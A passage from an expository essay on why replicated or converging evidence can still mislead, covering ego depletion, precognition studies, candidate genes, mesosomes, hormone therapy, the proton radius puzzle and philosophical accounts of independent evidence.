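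The objection has some merit. All 23 laboratories used the same task, so their agreement was strong evidence about that task but weaker evidence about the theory.

But Baumeister and Vohs had themselves passed this task on to the organisers, who had ruled out Baumeister's suggestions because they needed a computerised task that would work in any language. Another team had already published a successful result with a version of it in a leading journal, and nobody had objected then that the experiment did not involve self-control. If researchers count a task as valid when it produces the effect and invalid when it doesn't, no result from it can count against the theory. Baumeister and Vohs seem to have recognised this problem, since they accepted that the burden of proof was now theirs and promised a new study with well-tested procedures.

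Kathleen Vohs led that study, reported in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021). The team asked experts on ego depletion to propose tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how well each would work. Twenty laboratories chose the crossing-out task, with the habit restored, and then measured how long people persisted at puzzles they didn't know were impossible. The other 16 asked people to write a story and then estimate things such as the number of seeds in a watermelon. The depletion group had to write the story without the letters a and n.

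| Evidence | Size | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Published experiments, pooled in 2010 | 198 tests | 0.62 |
| Multi-laboratory study, 2016 | 23 laboratories, 2,141 people | 0.04 |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 laboratories, 3,531 people | 0.06 |
| Another multi-laboratory study, 2021 | 12 laboratories, 1,775 people | 0.10 |

Vohs and colleagues reported a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.02 to 0.14. They calculated that their data were 4.4 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one of around 0.30, the size they had specified beforehand. That ratio is strong evidence against a moderate effect but little evidence for or against a very small one.

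Their preregistered rules excluded 30 percent of the participants, far more than they had expected, mostly for errors in the crossing-out task, for not being native speakers or for using a phone. With everybody included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. They say the results could mean that there is no effect, that its reliability is still unknown, or that it exists but is small. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, think the study does not show whether the effect exists.

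The results from the two sets of tasks make it harder to blame weak manipulation again. Participants rated the restricted story as more demanding than the ordinary one by 3.09 standard deviations, yet the effect on their estimates was 0.01. The crossing-out tasks differed in difficulty by only 0.46 standard deviations, and the effect on the puzzles was 0.12. People in the depletion group gave up on the puzzles after about 16 and a half minutes, roughly 27 seconds sooner than the comparison group. The two versions also used different second tasks, so the comparison between them isn't clean, but it does not suggest that harder work depletes people more.

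Whether the true effect is zero or 0.1 makes little difference to how we should interpret the older literature. If it is 0.1, an experiment with 20 people per group has about a 5 percent chance of a significant result in the predicted direction, compared with 2.5 percent if it is zero. A researcher would need about 1,570 people per group to detect an effect of 0.1 four times out of five. Either way, most of the 0.62 must have come from selection, unless the earlier experimenters used much better tasks than the ones their own field later chose as the best.

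### Precognition as a test of the methods

Ego depletion was plausible, so its defenders could reasonably look for excuses. It is easier to see what a field's ordinary methods can produce when almost nobody believes the effect is real. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that seemed to show that people could sense the future. In one, participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and a computer chose the picture's position at random only after they had guessed. When the picture was erotic, participants guessed correctly 53.1 percent of the time.

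Francis notes that nine of Bem's ten findings were statistically significant and that the methods looked much like those of other psychologists. Francis argues that nine was too many given the power of the experiments (their chance of detecting an effect of the size Bem reported), although it was more than enough evidence by the field's usual standards. For example, an experiment with 32 people in each group has an even chance of detecting an effect when d is 0.5. Ten such experiments should yield about five significant results, and they will yield eight or more only about 5 percent of the time. A mismatch like the one Francis found shows that something is wrong with the set of experiments, but not whether Bem left out failures, adjusted the analyses or did something else.

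Replications did not settle the dispute. In 2015 Bem and three colleagues pooled 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries. The average effect was only 0.09, but chance would produce one that large about once in 8 billion times. Without Bem's own experiments, the average fell to 0.06 but was still highly significant. Anyone who accepts a psychological effect because dozens of laboratories agree on it would have to also accept precognition or explain why this case is different.

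The Transparent Psi Project tried to prevent selective reporting. Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues, who reported it in 2023, asked believers and sceptics to help design a repeat of the curtain experiment. Ten laboratories sent each result to a public archive as they collected it, so nobody could drop a session or try another analysis unnoticed. In nearly 38,000 guesses, about 2,100 participants were right 49.89 percent of the time. With that many guesses, chance moves the figure by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so a true rate of 53.1 percent would have been obvious.

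If precognition is impossible, the pooled experiments work like a negative control, a comparison in which there can be no real effect. They would then show that ordinary laboratories using ordinary methods can produce an average effect of 0.06 to 0.09 when no real effect exists. That is about as large as the effects in the unfiltered ego-depletion studies, although the comparison is not exact because the ego-depletion studies gave researchers much less room for selection. Believers in precognition helped design the project's test and agreed beforehand on what would count as failure, although a believer can still object that the project tested only one of Bem's experiments.

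### Candidate genes for depression

Genetics shows the same problem on a larger scale. From the 1990s, researchers looked for the causes of depression in candidate genes, chosen because their biology seemed relevant. The favourite was the gene for the protein that carries serotonin back into nerve cells, because common antidepressants act on that protein. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that people with one variant of the gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events. Hundreds of papers on this and other candidates followed.

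These studies of genes, stress and depression typically had a few hundred participants and many possible analyses. A team could vary the gene, the variant, the kind of stress, the definition of depression and the group of people, so a failed attempt rarely seemed to contradict earlier findings. If a team found an effect only in women, or only after childhood abuse, it could still count the study as a partial success.

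In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested the 18 most-studied candidate genes for depression, each of which had appeared in at least ten papers on the disorder. Their samples ranged from about 62,000 to 443,000 people. They tried several definitions of depression and kinds of hardship, and found no clear evidence linking any of the genes to depression, either alone or in combination with hardship. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

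Very large studies often measure depression and stress crudely, for example with a short questionnaire about events long ago, and crude measures weaken real associations. This could hide a small effect, but effects large enough to detect in a few hundred people should still be detectable in hundreds of thousands, even when badly weakened, so crude measurement is a poor defence of the original findings. Depression does run in families, and later studies that scanned the whole genome found many variants associated with it, each with a tiny influence. The candidate-gene researchers were right to look for genetic causes, but their samples were too small to give them a realistic chance of finding such small effects.

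### How much of the exaggeration is selection?

We can't tell from three notorious cases how common the problem is. In 2020 Amanda Kvarven, Eirik Strømland and Magnus Johannesson compared meta-analyses (pooled estimates from the published studies) with preregistered multi-laboratory replications for 15 psychological effects. The meta-analyses gave effects about three times as large as the replications did. Statistical corrections for publication bias narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and Kvarven and colleagues concluded that the corrections don't work well enough.

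Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, object that this conclusion assumes that bias explains the whole gap. They point out that effects with larger meta-analytic estimates also tended to be larger in the replications (a correlation of 0.72). A literature made up only of selectively reported noise could not have predicted the replications so well, though with only 15 effects the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.90.

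To test the worst case, they then discarded every significant result in the expected direction, keeping only the studies that a significance filter would have rejected. For the 13 effects where they could do this, the average fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but in 8 of the 13 the remaining studies still gave a larger effect than the replication did, which selection by significance alone can't explain.

Lewis and colleagues suggest that some of the difference is real, because experimenters adapt their materials to their own participants, whereas a multi-laboratory project gives everyone the same materials. In one original study, researchers asked non-Muslim British students to imagine talking to a British Muslim, to see whether this made them more willing to meet one. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites, spread over nine countries, also used Muslims as the other group, although prejudice towards Muslims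 probably varies between those countries. In another case, two of the team repeated an experiment on learning categories and at first found an effect of 0.17, compared with 1.49 in the original. The effect rose to 0.71 after they removed several small differences in procedure one by one.

The second example supports both explanations, since careful matching recovered a real effect but the original was still twice as large. The worst-case calculation also assumes that effect size did not influence which non-significant studies were published. If authors were more willing to write up near misses than clear failures, or had inflated their results but still fallen just short of significance, the non-significant studies would be biased too. Selection probably explains much of the threefold difference, but nobody has yet measured how much.

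### What a replication rate shows

The largest recent programme of this kind is SCORE, funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. They found a significant result in the same direction for 49.3 percent of the papers. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The Center for Open Science lists two companion studies, on whether other researchers can reproduce a published result from the same data and whether the result holds under a different analysis.

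The failed replications do not show that half of the findings are false, because a replication can fail even when the effect is real. A typical replication had a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect of the original size, but the original sizes were exaggerated. If the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with the typical 545 participants will detect it only about 65 percent of the time, so about a third of such replications would fail.

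The replication rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. The lowest comes from counting a replication as successful only if its confidence interval contains the original effect. An exaggerated original estimate will often fall outside that interval even if there is a real effect. The highest comes from pooling the original with the replication, which brings the selectively reported result back into the evidence. *An Evaluation of Statistical Methods for Aggregate Patterns of Replication Failure* (Schauer, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2021) shows that other common measures have similar defects. One measure counts a replication as successful if it falls within the range predicted from the original study. If that study was imprecise, the range is so wide that very different effects can count as a match.

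Some of the failures can't be due to chance. For 9.7 percent of the papers, Tyner and colleagues found a significant effect in the opposite direction. If every original finding had been a fluke, the expected figure would be about 2.5 percent. So in some cases the true effect must differ between settings, or one of the two studies must have had a bias of its own.

Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and a successful replication may share confounding or a faulty measure, and so agree on a result that both misinterpret. Suppose researchers find that children who eat breakfast get better marks, but the reason is that their families have more money. Other teams could preregister the study, recruit thousands of children and publish every result, and they would find the same association almost every time, even if giving children breakfast did nothing for their marks.

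## Different methods that agree on a wrong answer

Changing the method would not solve the breakfast problem. Researchers could compare children's marks in a single year, follow the same children for ten years, or start with teenagers who failed their exams and ask what they used to eat. These designs have different weak points, but the families who serve breakfast would still have more money, so researchers using any of them would find that breakfast goes with better marks.

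### How unlike methods come to share a bias

Family income causes confounding here. It affects both the supposed cause, breakfast, and the outcome, which produces a misleading association between them. Families differ in income however the study is designed, so switching designs doesn't remove the confounding unless the researchers themselves decide which children get breakfast, for example by tossing a coin.

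Methods can also share a bias because they draw on the same people or records. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people have a heart attack each year, whether or not they take a certain drug. People on the drug see their doctors more often, so the national records include 9 of the 10 attacks among users but only 6 of the 10 among non-users. One team compares all users with all non-users, another matches each user with a non-user of the same age and income, and a third compares users with siblings who don't take the drug. All three find 50 percent more heart attacks among users, because they all rely on records that miss more of the attacks among non-users.

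Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, do not count several statistical analyses of one dataset as separate lines of evidence. The analyses make different assumptions, but they all share the dataset's measurement errors and any unmeasured confounders. Lawlor and colleagues warn that if the analyses give similar answers, the shared answer is probably confounded. Wolters (2025), in *Triangulation in biomedical research*, recommends varying the data as well as the methods, and preferably the investigators too. A team that tries several methods itself may report only those whose results agree.

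A newer method may agree with an older one because scientists calibrated it using the older one. For example, biologists can estimate when two species split from a common ancestor by counting the differences in their DNA, but they need to know how fast such differences accumulate. They usually work out the rate from species whose split they have already dated from fossils. If those fossil dates are 20 percent too recent, the DNA dates will also be 20 percent too recent, and the two methods will agree on the wrong dates.

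Laboratory methods may also differ only in their later stages. If two laboratories extract a protein with the same solvent, and the solvent changes the protein's shape, they can then study it with different machines and agree on the wrong shape. Something like this happened to the microbiologists who studied mesosomes.

### Mesosomes

Bacteria are so small that a light microscope shows little of their internal structure. When biologists began examining them with electron microscopes in the 1950s, they saw bag-shaped folds of membrane, later called mesosomes. From about 1960 until the early 1980s, many biologists took these for real parts of the cell, comparable to the nucleus in larger cells.

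Mesosomes even had a possible function. François Jacob, Sydney Brenner and François Cuzin had proposed that a bacterium's DNA is attached to the plasma membrane, which encloses the cell's contents and could pull the two copies of the DNA apart as the cell grew. In *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a memoir of the period, Conrad Woldringh recalls that mesosomes often touched the DNA in thin slices of bacteria. The director of his laboratory in Amsterdam saw this as support for the proposal.

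Microscopists couldn't put a living bacterium straight into an electron microscope, because the instrument needs a vacuum and electrons can't pass through thick material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* describes how they prepared the cells. They usually began by fixing them with a chemical, most often osmium tetroxide, to preserve their structure. Some then embedded the cells in resin and cut them into extremely thin slices. Others froze the cells quickly and cracked them open, which tends to split them along their membranes. Structures called mesosomes appeared with both methods. Cutting and cracking should damage a cell in different ways, so a structure that appears after both is unlikely to come from the cutting or the freezing.

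Around 1967 Nanne Nanninga, who worked in the same laboratory as Woldringh, started to freeze and crack bacteria without fixing them first. He found no mesosomes, as he recounts in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*. When he fixed the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing them, mesosomes appeared.

| Preparation | Fixed first | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded in resin and sliced | Mesosomes | Not available, as the usual procedure began with fixing |
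| Frozen and cracked | Mesosomes | No mesosomes |

The absence of mesosomes from unfixed cells would have been weak evidence by itself, because the region that holds a bacterium's DNA is also hard to make out in frozen and cracked cells, and it certainly exists. Mesosomes reappeared when cells were fixed, which was much stronger evidence because only one step had changed.

Later work made it unlikely that mesosomes were real but fragile structures that unfixed cells lost before the water froze. Several experiments showed that the fixatives damage membranes, and in 1983 Jacques Dubochet and colleagues examined frozen bacteria without fixing, drying or staining them and saw no mesosomes. By the mid-1980s, microbiologists had concluded that mesosomes were an artefact. Nanninga remembers that at first he met disbelief and sometimes open hostility at conferences. In a 1971 paper he softened his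 opinion, advising only that "some care is needed" in interpreting fixed cells.

Philosophers disagree about what part agreement between methods played in the mesosome episode. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that it counts against robustness. As Culp (1994) summarises his case in *Defending Robustness*, microscopists had for 15 years interpreted pictures from a variety of preparations as evidence for mesosomes, so the different preparations had all supported an artefact. He also denied that microscopists used robustness to choose between conflicting pictures. He thought they reasoned in a circle, trusting a preparation if it gave the result they already believed and believing the result because they trusted the preparation.

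Culp replies that Rasmussen had not read enough of the research. On her fuller reading, the evidence against mesosomes eventually came from a wider range of techniques than the evidence for them, and microscopists were right to abandon mesosomes for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that nobody has found a way to measure how robust a body of evidence is. Without such a measure, biologists could not have worked out which side had the more robust evidence while some preparations showed mesosomes and others didn't.

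Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, thinks that agreement had little to do with either the mistake or its correction. He calls the microscopists' method "reliable process reasoning", meaning that they trusted a picture when they had reason to think the procedure behind it was reliable. They accepted mesosomes while they trusted chemical fixing, and rejected them after learning what it did to membranes. Hudson argues that if they had relied on robustness, they would never have believed in mesosomes, because the evidence conflicted. Another philosopher, Marcel Weber, sees an ordinary demonstration that the fixative caused the mesosomes.

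Hudson and Weber describe Nanninga's comparison best. He changed one step and observed the result, which would have been informative no matter how many other preparations agreed. Culp's account may better explain why other biologists changed their minds, because Nanninga's pictures of cracked cells had not convinced them. Rasmussen is right that variety misled people, but the preparations varied in how they were sliced and frozen, and those that agreed shared the fixative.

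An artefact can still be informative if it appears more often under some conditions than others. In *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont*, structures like mesosomes were common in bacteria treated with a natural toxin and inconspicuous in untreated ones. The paper's authors know that fixing produces such structures, and interpret the difference as a sign that the toxin had altered the membranes.

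### Hormones and heart disease

A preparation step affects only the laboratories that use it, but confounding can affect research much more widely, as it seems to have done with hormone replacement therapy. This treatment replaces the oestrogen that the ovaries stop making at menopause, and often adds a second hormone, a progestin, to protect the womb from cancer. Doctors prescribed it for hot flushes and, by the 1990s, also in the hope of preventing heart disease.

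Several study designs supported that hope. In case-control studies, researchers compared past hormone use in women with and without heart disease. In cohort studies, they asked healthy women about hormone use and then tracked who fell ill. Other researchers compared X-ray images of the arteries of users and non-users. In 1991 Meir Stampfer and Graham Colditz pooled the published studies and found that users had 56 percent of the risk of non-users (a relative risk of 0.56).

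There was also a plausible mechanism. Oestrogen lowers LDL cholesterol, which clogs arteries, and raises HDL cholesterol, which people with healthy hearts tend to have more of. A trial called PEPI, which assigned 875 women to different treatments at random, confirmed both effects in 1995. Then came randomised trials that were large enough to count heart attacks:

| Study | Participants | Relative risk of coronary heart disease (95 percent interval) |
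|---|---|---|
| Nurses' Health Study, oestrogen, 1991 | 48,470 women | 0.56 (0.40–0.80) |
| Nurses' Health Study, oestrogen and progestin, 1996 | 59,337 women | 0.39 (0.19–0.78) |
| HERS trial, oestrogen and progestin, 1998 | 2,763 women who already had heart disease | 0.99 (0.80–1.22) |
| Women's Health Initiative trial, oestrogen and progestin, 2002 | 16,608 women | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) |
| Women's Health Initiative trial, oestrogen alone, 2004 | 10,739 women without a womb | 0.91 (0.75–1.12) |

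The 2002 result was 37 cases a year per 10,000 women on hormones, against 30 on placebo. A later analysis of the same trial lowered the estimated relative risk to 1.24, so the harm was small and somewhat uncertain. The large benefit that the cohort studies had reported was clearly absent.

The cholesterol measurements had been correct. In the 2002 trial, hormones lowered LDL by about 13 percent and raised HDL by about 7 percent compared with placebo. But they also doubled the rate of blood clots in the veins, and a treatment that improves cholesterol can still harm the heart in another way. The rise in HDL may also have done little to prevent heart disease. Davey Smith, in *Triangulation and Mendelian randomization*, notes that people with high HDL have low rates of heart disease, but that dalcetrapib, a drug that raised HDL, did not reduce heart disease in a trial. The argument that hormones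 would protect the heart by improving cholesterol therefore rested partly on observational studies, which may have been confounded in much the same way as the studies of hormones.

Women who took hormones differed from women who didn't even before treatment. In a study of several hundred women in Pittsburgh, those who later chose hormones were better educated and more active before menopause, and had lower blood pressure and higher HDL. In the 1980s, Diana Petitti and colleagues noticed that users were also less likely to die from accidents, suicide and homicide, which oestrogen was unlikely to prevent. When Linda Humphrey and colleagues pooled the studies that accounted for social and economic status, they found no lower risk of heart disease among users.

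Income and education explain less in the Nurses' Health Study, where all the women had similar jobs. Part of the problem there was probably when the researchers started counting. In the 2002 trial, the extra heart disease was concentrated in the first year of treatment. Researchers who ask a cohort about hormones every two years can miss women who start treatment and fall ill before the next questionnaire, and the long-term users in the cohort are the women who got through the early period safely. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data as if it came from a trial, comparing women who had just started hormones with similar women who had not, and found a relative risk of heart disease of 0.96.

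Defenders of the treatment reply that the trials enrolled the wrong women. Participants in the Women's Health Initiative were 63 on average, and many had gone through menopause more than ten years earlier, whereas most of the nurses started treatment close to menopause. Oestrogen might protect healthy arteries but do nothing for diseased ones, or even harm them. Experiments on monkeys suggested this, since oestrogen slowed artery disease when started as soon as the ovaries were removed, but not when started years later.

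The trials give this reply some support. In 2007 Jacques Rossouw and colleagues combined both parts of the Women's Health Initiative and found a relative risk of 0.76 for women less than 10 years past menopause, 1.10 for those 10 to 19 years past it and 1.28 for those 20 or more years past it. Chance alone would produce a trend this strong about 2 percent of the time, which did not meet the team's stricter threshold of 1 percent. The interval for the first group ran from 0.50 to 1.16. A Danish trial of about 1,000 women who had recently reached menopause recorded 16 deaths or serious heart problems with treatment and 33 without. The difference is large, but the numbers are small and the women knew whether they were taking hormones.

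Women who start hormones early may therefore get a modest benefit. Hernán and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the nurses, with a relative risk of 0.84 for those who started within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the rest. But except in the small Danish trial, even the estimates for early starters are well short of the halving of risk that the original studies reported. Several study designs had agreed on that figure, but their agreement could not show how much of the reduction was due to the hormones rather than to other characteristics of the women who took them.

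Vitamin E is a simpler example, involving some of the same people. In 1993 the Nurses' Health Study reported a relative risk of coronary disease of 0.59 among women who had taken vitamin E supplements for more than two years. A separate study of male health professionals found 0.63 among men who had taken them for at least two years. Laboratory work again supplied a mechanism, since vitamin E protects LDL from a chemical change that helps it build up in arteries. But when researchers pooled seven large randomised trials in 2004, the relative risk of serious cardiovascular events was 0.98, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.03.

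Both cohort studies had adjusted for smoking and other known risks. Davey Smith lists characteristics that his group compared with vitamin E levels in women's blood, including social class in childhood, access to a car, reliance on a state pension, exercise and leg length, which partly reflects nutrition in early life. A questionnaire about adult habits captures few of these. Menopause can't explain the vitamin E results, so a cohort study can evidently make a useless pill look as if it prevents 4 heart attacks in 10.

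### The size of the proton

In medicine, the same people can appear in every study. By contrast, physicists measured the proton's radius by two methods that had very little in common, and the results still agreed on a value that now looks about 4 percent too large.

A proton has no hard surface, so physicists define its radius by how widely its electric charge is spread. They measure it in femtometres, or millionths of a nanometre. One method fires electrons at hydrogen and records how they bounce off. The result depends on Q, which measures how hard the electron hits the proton. Compared with a proton that had all its charge at a single point, the strength of the interaction is:

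G = 1 − Q²r²/6 + smaller terms

Here r is the radius, which determines the slope of the curve at Q = 0. Nobody can measure that point, because an electron that transfers no momentum hasn't bounced. Physicists instead fit a curve to the measurements they have and extend it to Q = 0.

The other method measures the colours of light that hydrogen absorbs. An electron in one of hydrogen's S states spends a tiny part of its time inside the proton, where the attraction is weaker, and this slightly changes its energy. Miller (2026), in *The Proton Radius Puzzle*, gives a simplified formula for the energy of level n:

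energy = −R/n² + L/n³

R is the Rydberg constant, which sets the overall scale, and L is about 8,172 + 1.56r² megahertz. Because R and r are both unknown, physicists need to measure at least two transitions between levels.

By 2010, hydrogen measurements put the proton's charge radius at 0.876 ± 0.008 femtometres, and the most precise scattering experiment, at Mainz in Germany, put it at 0.879 ± 0.008. *Low-energy Muon-Nucleon scattering experiment* (2026) describes the two methods as consistent for several decades, but this somewhat overstates the agreement. Miller dates the first hydrogen measurements that were sensitive enough to the mid-1990s, and *The Charge Radius of the Proton* (2011) notes that twelve scattering values published between 1963 and 2005 ranged from 0.8 to 0.9.

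In 2010 Randolf Pohl and colleagues measured the proton's radius using muonic hydrogen, in which a muon replaces the electron. A muon is about 200 times heavier than an electron, so it orbits about 200 times closer to the proton, and the proton's size affects its energy millions of times more. The team first tuned its laser to the frequency expected from the accepted radius and found no signal. They found one only after retuning the laser to a frequency that implied a radius of 0.842 femtometres. A more precise measurement in 2013 gave 0.8409 ± 0.0004 femtometres.

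An error in the laser could not explain the difference. Moving from the old radius to the new one changes the muonic frequency by about 75 gigahertz, and the team had calibrated the laser to within 0.3. Some theorists suggested that protons attract muons and electrons differently, which would have contradicted the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. Others went back to ordinary hydrogen. These are the results that Miller lists:

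| Year | Transition in ordinary hydrogen | Radius (femtometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2S–4P | 0.8335 ± 0.0095 |
| 2018 | 1S–3S | 0.877 ± 0.013 |
| 2019 | 2S–2P | 0.833 ± 0.010 |
| 2020 | 1S–3S | 0.8482 ± 0.0038 |
| 2022 | 2S–8D | 0.8584 ± 0.0051 |
| 2026 | 2S–6P | 0.8406 ± 0.0015 |
| 2026 | 2S–8S, 9S and 10S | 0.8433 ± 0.0031 |

The 2S–6P result is the most persuasive. In *Sub-part-per-trillion test of the Standard Model with atomic hydrogen* (2026), Maisenbacher, Wirthl and colleagues located the centre of a spectral line to one part in 15,000 of its width. Their proton radius matches the value from muonic hydrogen and is 5.5 standard errors from the value accepted in 2014. The team also used blind analysis, according to *Precision spectroscopy of the 2S-nP transitions in atomic hydrogen* (2025), a thesis on the experiment.

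Miller considers the puzzle solved, with a radius of about 0.84. The committee that recommends values for physical constants was more cautious in its 2022 review, but that review predates the two 2026 measurements. One conflict remains, between the result in *Precision Spectroscopy of 2S-nS Transitions in Atomic Hydrogen* (Bullis, Tavis and colleagues, 2026) and the same group's 2022 result. The two differ by 2.5 standard errors, and the group has looked for the reason without finding it.

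Physicists understand fairly well how scattering could have given the wrong radius. When Q² is 0.1 (in the usual units), a radius of 0.88 instead of 0.84 changes G by only about 0.1 percent, which is very hard to measure. When Q² is 1, the difference is ten times larger, but the bend in the curve has a similar effect, so the answer depends on which curve physicists choose. *The size of the proton* (2012) reports that fitting the Mainz data with a curve constrained by particle theory gave 0.84 instead of 0.88. Earlier analyses of this type had also given small values, including one in 1996.

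Physicists kept arguing about which curve to fit to the data. *The Proton Radius from Electron Scattering Data* (2015) obtained 0.84 from the measurements at the lowest Q². Sick (2018), in *Proton charge radius from electron scattering*, used what physicists know about the proton's outer edge to restrict the choice of curve, and got 0.887 ± 0.012 from the data collected before 2010. An earlier review with the same title as Miller's, *The Proton Radius Puzzle* (2015), concluded only that the uncertainty must be larger than the published figures.

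The choice of curve may not fully explain the disagreement, because the measurements themselves differ. A newer experiment in the United States, PRad, reached much lower values of Q² and reported 0.831 ± 0.014 in 2019. Its data agree with those from Mainz at low Q² but not at higher values, and nobody has explained why.

The error in the older hydrogen value is harder to trace. Miller points out that nearly all the individual results combined the same 1S–2S transition with another one, so they were not independent. He thinks the stated uncertainty was therefore too small. But physicists know the 1S–2S frequency to 4 parts in 10¹⁵, far too precisely for an error in it to have shifted the radius by 4 percent, and Maisenbacher and colleagues find that sharing it creates almost no correlation between the newer results.

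The second transition is a more likely source of error. Several of the most precise early measurements came from one laboratory in Paris, so they could have shared a flaw in technique. By Miller's formula, replacing the old radius with the new one changes the 2S–8S frequency by only about 14 kilohertz. Bullis and colleagues report that the laser light used in such measurements typically shifts the frequency by 100 to 400 kilohertz, which experimenters have to correct for. An error of 4 to 14 percent in that correction would have been enough to explain the difference, though there is no evidence that the Paris group made one.

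None of this explains why the two methods were wrong by the same amount. Chance is a more plausible explanation than it first appears, because the true uncertainties were probably larger than stated. Miller notes that the three early hydrogen measurements that did not need the Rydberg constant gave 0.868 ± 0.022. *The Charge Radius of the Proton* allowed for many possible curves and got 0.870 from scattering, with an uncertainty of about 0.026. With errors of that size, two unrelated methods would both be at least this far off in the same direction about 3 percent of the time.

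Expectation may also have contributed to the agreement. From 2002 the committee on constants combined hydrogen results with a reanalysis of the scattering data that favoured a large radius. Physicists who had to choose between curves knew which answer the other method gave, and the fits that gave 0.84 did not become the standard ones. This evidence is circumstantial, and nobody has shown that any team chose its curve to match the other method.

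New scattering experiments may settle part of the question. PRad-II, which began taking data in March 2026, should reduce PRad's uncertainty by a factor of almost four. MUSE, in Switzerland, finished its main run in December 2025 and compares electrons with muons in a single apparatus. If PRad-II also finds 0.84, physicists will still have to find out what was wrong at Mainz. If it finds 0.88, scattering and spectroscopy will disagree again, and the choice of curve will no longer be enough to explain why.

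## What makes two lines of evidence independent

The two methods of measuring the proton's radius relied on quite different physics and still agreed on a value that now looks wrong, so using different equipment evidently doesn't guarantee independent results. Philosophers have proposed several stricter definitions of independence and often test them on a simple case, the Brownian motion that Perrin studied.

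In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that *Clarkia pulchella* pollen grains kept moving in water. He later saw the same movement in other pollens and in powdered minerals, and physicists after him saw it in other liquids and under other conditions. Perrin cited these experiments as evidence that the movement starts inside the liquid, as Einstein's molecular theory of 1905 implied. (This argument is separate from his thirteen calculations of Avogadro's number.) A definition of independence that is meant to describe how scientists reason should therefore count these experiments as independent. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that the standard definitions do not.

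### Three definitions in terms of probability

On the simplest definition, two methods are independent if getting a result by one doesn't change the probability of getting it by the other. This is what independence means for a pair of dice:

P(both find the result) = P(first finds it) × P(second finds it)

The definition suits dice better than evidence, because two methods whose results both depend on the truth should usually agree. Suppose half of all candidate drugs work, and a good trial gives positive results for 80 percent of the working drugs and 5 percent of the useless ones. Before any trial, a given drug has a 43 percent chance of a positive result. After one positive trial, the chance that a second will be positive is 76 percent, even if the two trials share no errors. Brown's experiments don't meet the definition either, because anyone who has seen dust jitter in water will be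 more inclined to expect it in alcohol.

Wimsatt proposed a weaker condition, reliability independence, which requires only that the methods' failures be unrelated. This condition is attractive because, as he calculated, each added method makes it less likely that all the methods will fail together. Schupbach compares the result to a web, which is at least as strong as its strongest strand, whereas a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

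Brown's experiments don't meet this condition either. His experiments with pollen and mineral dust could both mislead because of something in the water, the container or the way he mixed in the particles. Perrin needed both experiments, but if we learned that the pollen experiment was misleading, we would have good reason to trust the dust experiment less.

Branden Fitelson proposed a third definition, confirmational independence, which Elisabeth Lloyd later applied to climate models. Two results are independent in this sense if each adds the same amount of support to a hypothesis whether or not we already have the other. This holds if the results are unrelated both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Their likelihood ratios then multiply, so if two positive trials each have a ratio of 16, their joint ratio is 256.

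A hypothesis can be false in many ways, and this can make two results dependent. Suppose that if the liquid does not make pollen move, there is an even chance that something in pollen makes every kind move and an even chance that no pollen moves. Movement in one kind of pollen then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the liquid. After that, movement in a second kind has a ratio of only 1, because the two remaining explanations, the liquid and something in pollen, both guarantee it. The support from the second result depends on having seen the first, so the two are not confirmationally independent.

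Schupbach thinks that relaxing all three definitions to require only partial independence would miss the point. Brown's experiments were far from independent, since they had nearly everything in common, and it's not obvious that they would have been more useful to Perrin if they had shared less.

### Methods with separate causes of error

In *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016) defend independence by tying it to the physical processes that produce the data. Scientists have to establish that an effect is real before asking which theory explains it. To do that, they need to know whether the instruments, samples or procedures could have produced the result without the effect. Two methods are independent for this purpose if they work by different causal processes and share no systematic errors. Their failures are then unrelated, and each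 result supports the effect as strongly as it would alone.

An attraction of this account is that researchers can investigate independence case by case. Whether two methods are independent depends on the question. For example, functional MRI tracks oxygen in the blood, while magnetoencephalography (MEG) tracks the tiny currents produced when nerve cells communicate. They are fairly independent ways of finding out which part of the brain is active, but much less independent ways of finding out what a person is thinking, because both then rely on the same assumptions about what each part of the brain does.

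Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply to Schupbach that two methods can be independent even if they share some factors, such as the scientists' need for oxygen, as long as they don't share a plausible cause that could be mistaken for the effect. They accept that switching from one pollen to another is a useful check, but they don't consider it triangulation because it controls only for errors related to the particle. They give Perrin's work on Avogadro's number as a better example of triangulation.

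Their account handles that case well, but it does not cover Brown's experiments. It also makes independence hard to recognise when the shared error lies outside the apparatus. Two teams may build unrelated instruments and still both stop looking for faults once their results match the same textbook value. Kuorikoski and Marchionni could count that habit as part of the process that produced the data, but comparing the instruments would not reveal it.

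Different causal processes may not be enough even when both results are correct. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, imagine a detective with a list of suspects, half of them from the Californian town of La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood:

| | Suspects from La Jolla | Other suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 60% | 40% |
| Type A blood | 60% | 40% |
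| Both | 20% | 40% |

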